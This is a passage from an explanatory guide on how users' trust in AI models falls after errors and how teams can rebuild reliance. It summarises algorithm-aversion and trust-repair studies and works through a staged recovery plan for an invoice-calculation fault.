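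People may react much more strongly. Imagine a user whose trust is the probability they would give that the next answer is right. After a failure, the user closes 30% of the gap between that figure and 0, and after a success, 10% of the gap to 1. (This is a simpler relative of the Li and Steyvers model, with invented rates.) One failure takes trust from 0.90 to 0.63. After *n* successes in a row, trust is

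1 − 0.37 × 0.9ⁿ.

This user's trust passes 0.85 after nine successes in a row and returns to 0.90 after 13. An assistant that is right 90% of the time has a 25% chance of getting 13 in a row right, so the next error usually comes before trust recovers. In the long run, the user's trust averages 0.75, 15 points too low.

### When a large drop is justified

The figure of 90 in 101 applies only if the new error came from the same assistant doing the same kind of work. If the assistant misreads the first French contract it is given, its record on English contracts is poor evidence of how well it will read the next French one, and that single error is most of the evidence the team has.

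An error is also more informative after a recent update. Suppose there is a 95% chance that an update left the error rate at 10% and a 5% chance that it raised the rate to 50%. An error on the first output raises the probability of a bad update from 5% to 21%, and an error on the next output raises it to 57%. The expected error rate rises from 12% to 18% and then to 33%, so after two such errors the team should stop and test the assistant.

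Confident errors also matter more. If an assistant's stated 99% confidence is accurate, one in 100 of its answers at that level is wrong. If it is right only 92% of the time, eight in 100 are wrong. A single wrong answer at 99% therefore multiplies by eight the odds that its accuracy is 92% rather than 99%. Users are also least likely to check these answers.

A severe error may not be evidence of a higher error rate, but it can show that the team underestimated the loss an error can cause. If it does, more outputs are worth checking under the checking rule.

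### Algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm that outperforms the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing errors causes it. In their first experiment, 361 people used business students' applications to predict how each student had ranked in their class, as a percentile. First, some saw 15 predictions by a statistical model along with the right answers, some made 15 predictions of their own and saw the answers, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine their bonus on ten more students.

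People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This cost them money, because people's errors were larger than the model's. The usual explanation is that people judge an algorithm's mistakes too harshly, but participants' estimates of how often each forecaster would come within five percentiles of the right answer suggest a slightly different one. The actual figures in the last row follow from the bonuses each method would have earned.

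| What participants had seen | Estimate for the model | Estimate for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Their own predictions | 47.6% | 27.2% |
| The model's predictions | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Both | 36.7% | 31.6% |
| Actual | 17.8% | 13.8% |

People who saw the model's errors lowered their estimate of its accuracy, which brought the estimate closer to the truth, but they still greatly overestimated their own accuracy. Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, but they should have lost at least as much in their own predictions. This is another reason for a track record to show how often people are wrong when working alone.

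The effect also appeared when the alternative to the model was another participant's predictions. It appeared again in a second task, ranking US states by number of airline passengers, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 people, and they found the effect again. The effect was not always large, though. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

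Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which participants who had not seen the model's errors were also more confident in it than in themselves. Participants in those experiments also had less flexibility than most office workers. They had to choose a single forecaster for all the remaining predictions, whereas someone with an assistant can accept some outputs and check others.

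### Letting people change the output

People are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its answers, as Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In the first study, 288 people predicted students' test scores after learning that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In another study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. The model was chosen by 71% of people who could adjust its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 68% of those limited to 2, and 47% of those who could not change them.

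These people chose before they had any experience of the model, so the results concern reluctance to start using it, not recovery after an error. A fourth study, with 818 people, comes closer to testing recovery. Participants made ten forecasts, either with the model's figures fixed or with some freedom to adjust them, and then learned how large the errors had been. Only those with fixed figures became significantly less satisfied and less confident. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of the people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

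In that second round, people who could make limited adjustments had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the model unchanged (18.2). The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. Participants chose their own method, so careful forecasters may have chosen differently from careless ones.

Being able to edit made people more willing to use the model but did not improve the model itself. Most assistants that draft text already allow editing, so there may be little left to gain. Tightly limiting changes would also be a mistake where users have information the assistant lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which supply-chain forecasters reduced errors with large adjustments but not with small ones.

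### Reactions to errors by generative AI

People do not always overreact to errors by newer assistants. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 US adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which would earn them 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

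| Errors in ten | Average bid | Value at the success rate shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is 50 cents times the share of diagrams the tool got right. This value falls by 20 cents between one error and five, but bids fell by only 6 cents. Participants seem to have undervalued a good tool and reacted too weakly to further errors. But they had to write their own prompts, so they may have thought their own skill mattered more than the tool's record. Everyone saw at least one error, so the study can't show the effect of the first one.

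Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to do more damage than errors on hard ones, because they make a tool seem unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant. A mistake on a simple task therefore won't necessarily drive away more users than a mistake on a hard one.

In the conversation experiments, participants who received feedback adjusted their reliance to the language model's record, but Jones and colleagues did not see the same adjustment when the adviser was another participant. This result supports the idea that people learn more from a machine's mistakes than from a person's.

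People sometimes reject good advice for reasons other than past errors. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US public failed to follow correct algorithmic advice at a rate of 45.1%, and those at West Point, the US military academy, at a rate of 44.4%. The paper describes this as algorithm aversion, but notes that the study cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

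*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about invented facts in ChatGPT's answers. Of those who used such assistants, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some of those whose trust fell a lot apparently lost it during the survey, when they read an example. Others said they trusted the answers less only when a mistake would matter, which is consistent with the checking rule.

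These reports of trust don't show whether anyone used ChatGPT less or checked it more. None of the studies discussed here compares people's real use of an assistant before and after a known failure. Conversation records show what users say next but, as Biswas and Lin point out, not most of their later decisions. A vendor could learn more by comparing usage before and after a fault with a known date, such as the bugs that affected Claude in August 2025.

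### Confident errors and slow recovery

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tracked reliance after a run of confident errors. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence. For each one, they judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't look up the answers.

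For one group, the AI's confidence was a good guide throughout. For another, the AI answered questions 11 to 15 wrongly with 70% to 100% confidence, then went back to normal. The second group bet 5 cents on average and got 78% of its judgements right, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the first group. Five right answers given with low confidence also lowered bets, but by less.

A further experiment varied the number of confident errors.

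| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 118 cents |

A single confident error had no statistically significant effect on bets. After five such errors, people's ability to judge which answers were right had almost recovered by the last 20 questions, but their bets had not.

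Some of that caution was sensible. The five errors were the only wrong answers with stated confidence above 70%, but a participant could expect to see only about 14 correct ones in the session, so answers at that level were right about three-quarters of the time. Participants could not know that the fault was over. Someone who knew the cause and had evidence of a fix could have set the five errors aside.

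Distrust also spread to unaffected tasks. When the confident errors occurred only in mathematics or only in trivia, participants bet less on both kinds of question, although the drop was larger for the affected kind (about 0.9 cents, against 0.5 for the other). Such broad distrust may be wise when nobody knows the cause of a fault. Once the team has found the cause, telling users which tasks are unaffected could prevent underreliance.

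Older research on industrial automation found similar delays. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant could switch between automatic and manual control. Even a brief fault affected trust over several trials. Trust, self-confidence and each operator's own bias together accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controllers.

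An operator who trusts the automation again may still prefer manual control out of self-confidence. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) reports that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. When disturbances affected manual control instead, very few switched to automatic, even when staying in manual led to a catastrophic failure. People noticed the machine's limits more readily than their own, as in the table of business-student estimates.

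People can trust automation less without using it less. Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. After an assistant makes a mistake, checking its work more closely for a while is often better than abandoning it.

### Apologies, explanations, promises and denials

Most research on repairing trust involves robots. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) provides typical wordings, which the table uses for everything except the correction.

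| Repair | Example | Evidence that the fault is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | "I'm sorry for the mistake." | None |
| Explanation | "I mixed up the room numbers" | Some, if a person can confirm the cause and that someone has removed it |
| Promise | "I'll make sure it doesn't happen again." | None until the robot has kept it for a while |
| Denial | "I didn't make a mistake." | None, though records may show that it is true |
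| Demonstrated correction | The robot makes the delivery again, correctly | One success |

How well each repair restores trust seems to depend on the situation. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that apologies in which the robot takes the blame can do better than denials, and that a denial can do worse than no response. However, *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors. Neither result depends on which explanation is true, so a designer who chose wording only for how much trust it restored could mislead users.

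Promising to improve after an error can backfire. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite one experiment in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than if it had offered no response. A chatbot's promise is even weaker, because saying "I won't do that again" does not by itself change the underlying model.

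Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a robot that failed in three of them. Average trust fell from 6.66 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale after the first failure. The robot then continued without acknowledging the failure, apologised vaguely because something "might have gone wrong", or apologised and named the fault. When it named a fault in picking up or placing a piece, it also corrected the mistake.

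For those two kinds of fault, both apologies led to higher trust than no response. The vague apology and the specific one with a correction did not differ significantly in their effect on trust, although only the second gave people useful information. With 54 participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, an assistant can apparently win back trust by apologizing, even if it hasn't identified its mistake. After a 15-second freeze that resolved itself, neither apology significantly affected trust.

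Trust did not depend significantly on whether the robot repeated one fault or made three different ones. But people rated the robot as less intelligent after a second failure if it was a new kind of failure. A repeated fault is easier to work around, which is a reason to tell users exactly what went wrong, even before there is a fix.

Attempts to repair trust also become less effective after repeated errors. Innovation Toronto reports that in *Three strikes and you are out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made several mistakes, and tested apologies, denials, explanations and promises. None of the four fully restored trust after three violations, according to the University of Michigan, where the researchers work. *When Robots Say No* raises the objection that the mistakes may have come too close together for trust to recover. The result may also partly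 reflect good judgment, since it would be a mistake to fully trust a robot that keeps failing.

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared routine, empathetic and explanatory chatbot apologies in written scenarios. People broadly preferred explanatory apologies but did not agree on a suitable apology for an invented fact. The study had no version without an apology and did not follow anyone's later use, so it is evidence about preferences only. An assistant's explanation of its own mistake may also be wrong, so someone should confirm it before users rely on it.

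### Returning to use in steps

After an error, a team can use evidence rather than apologies to rebuild its reliance on an assistant. Suppose the assistant does 200 invoice calculations a week, and a customer complains that an invoice includes the same late fee twice.

1. Contain the damage. The team pauses all the assistant's invoice calculations, corrects the invoice, and saves the request, the settings, the model version and the stated confidence.
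2. Classify the failure. Someone runs the same request ten times and gets the double fee in four of them, so this is a recurring fault and not a single slip. They also check whether the model or its instructions changed recently.
3. Search for similar cases. The last two weeks' 400 calculations include 40 with a late fee. The team regrades all 40, along with a random 40 of the others, and finds a charge counted twice in 10 of the first group and none of the second.
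4. Narrow the use. The assistant goes back to invoices without late fees, and people calculate the rest. Finding none in 40 leaves room for a rate of up to about 7%, so the team also looks for double charges in its weekly sample.
5. Test the fix. The team changes the instructions and tries them on 30 late-fee calculations that it did not use when writing the fix. It also reruns some that the assistant used to get right, in case the fix has broken them.
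6. Widen the use in stages, each with a required number of clean cases.

If the fix had done nothing, 25% of late-fee calculations would still contain the fault, and the chance of 30 clean results would be about 1 in 5,600. Eleven clean results would be enough to show that the fix helped, but the team needs more because it wants to know how often the fault still occurs. By the rule of three, 30 clean results put the rate below about 10%.

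| Stage | Late-fee calculations | Clean cases before moving on | Rate of the fault ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The assistant does test cases only | 30 | Above 10% |
| Full checking | A person checks every fee | 60 | Above 5% |
| Partial checking | A person checks fees where the error would cost more than 250 | 60 more, or 120 in all | Above 2.5% |
| Ordinary use | A person checks fees where the error would cost more than 500 | The weekly sample continues | – |

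The cost limits come from the checking rule. If checking a fee costs 10 and catches 80% of double charges, then at an error rate of 5%, the check is worthwhile if a double charge would cost more than 10 ÷ (0.8 × 0.05), or 250. At 2.5%, the limit is 500. If a double charge could cost 5,000, the team would need about 1,200 clean cases before dropping the check, so keeping it is simpler.

With 20 late-fee calculations a week, full checking lasts three weeks and partial checking at least three more. A team willing to act on its best guess could move faster. With no errors in *n* cases and no other information, a standard estimate of the error rate (Laplace's rule of succession) is 1/(*n* + 2), which falls to 2.5% after 38 cases instead of 120. Relying on this estimate is reasonable if the error is easy to reverse.

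A case counts as clean only if the fault could have occurred in it and a careful grader found that it didn't. An invoice without a late fee doesn't count, and neither does an output that nobody checked. During partial checking, some of the 60 clean cases must therefore come from a random sample of the cheaper invoices, which would otherwise go unchecked. The 60 cases rule out double-charge rates above 5% if graders would catch every double charge, but only rates above 6.25% if they would catch 80%.

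The team should count other mistakes toward the ordinary error rate. An assistant with a 7% error rate has only about a 1% chance of producing 60 outputs without an error, so a team that required this would almost never return the assistant to wider use. If the double fee recurs, the team returns to narrow use, looks for a better fix and restarts the count. It should also restart the count when the model changes.

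The user in the first example, whose trust passed 0.85 after nine successes, was too harsh on an ordinary error. Here the same user would be too forgiving, because nine successes in a row are compatible with a fault that still occurs in up to 28% of cases.

Users need to see this evidence too, or they may keep avoiding an assistant that now works. A useful notice would state which invoices had the problem, when the team changed the instructions, how many late-fee calculations the team has checked since, and how many double charges it found. The team can then compare how often people accept and check the assistant's calculations, with and without late fees, before the fault and after the fix. The comparison can show whether people are too distrustful, because they still redo invoices that never had the problem, or too trusting, because they stopped checking late fees before the 60 clean cases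 were confirmed.
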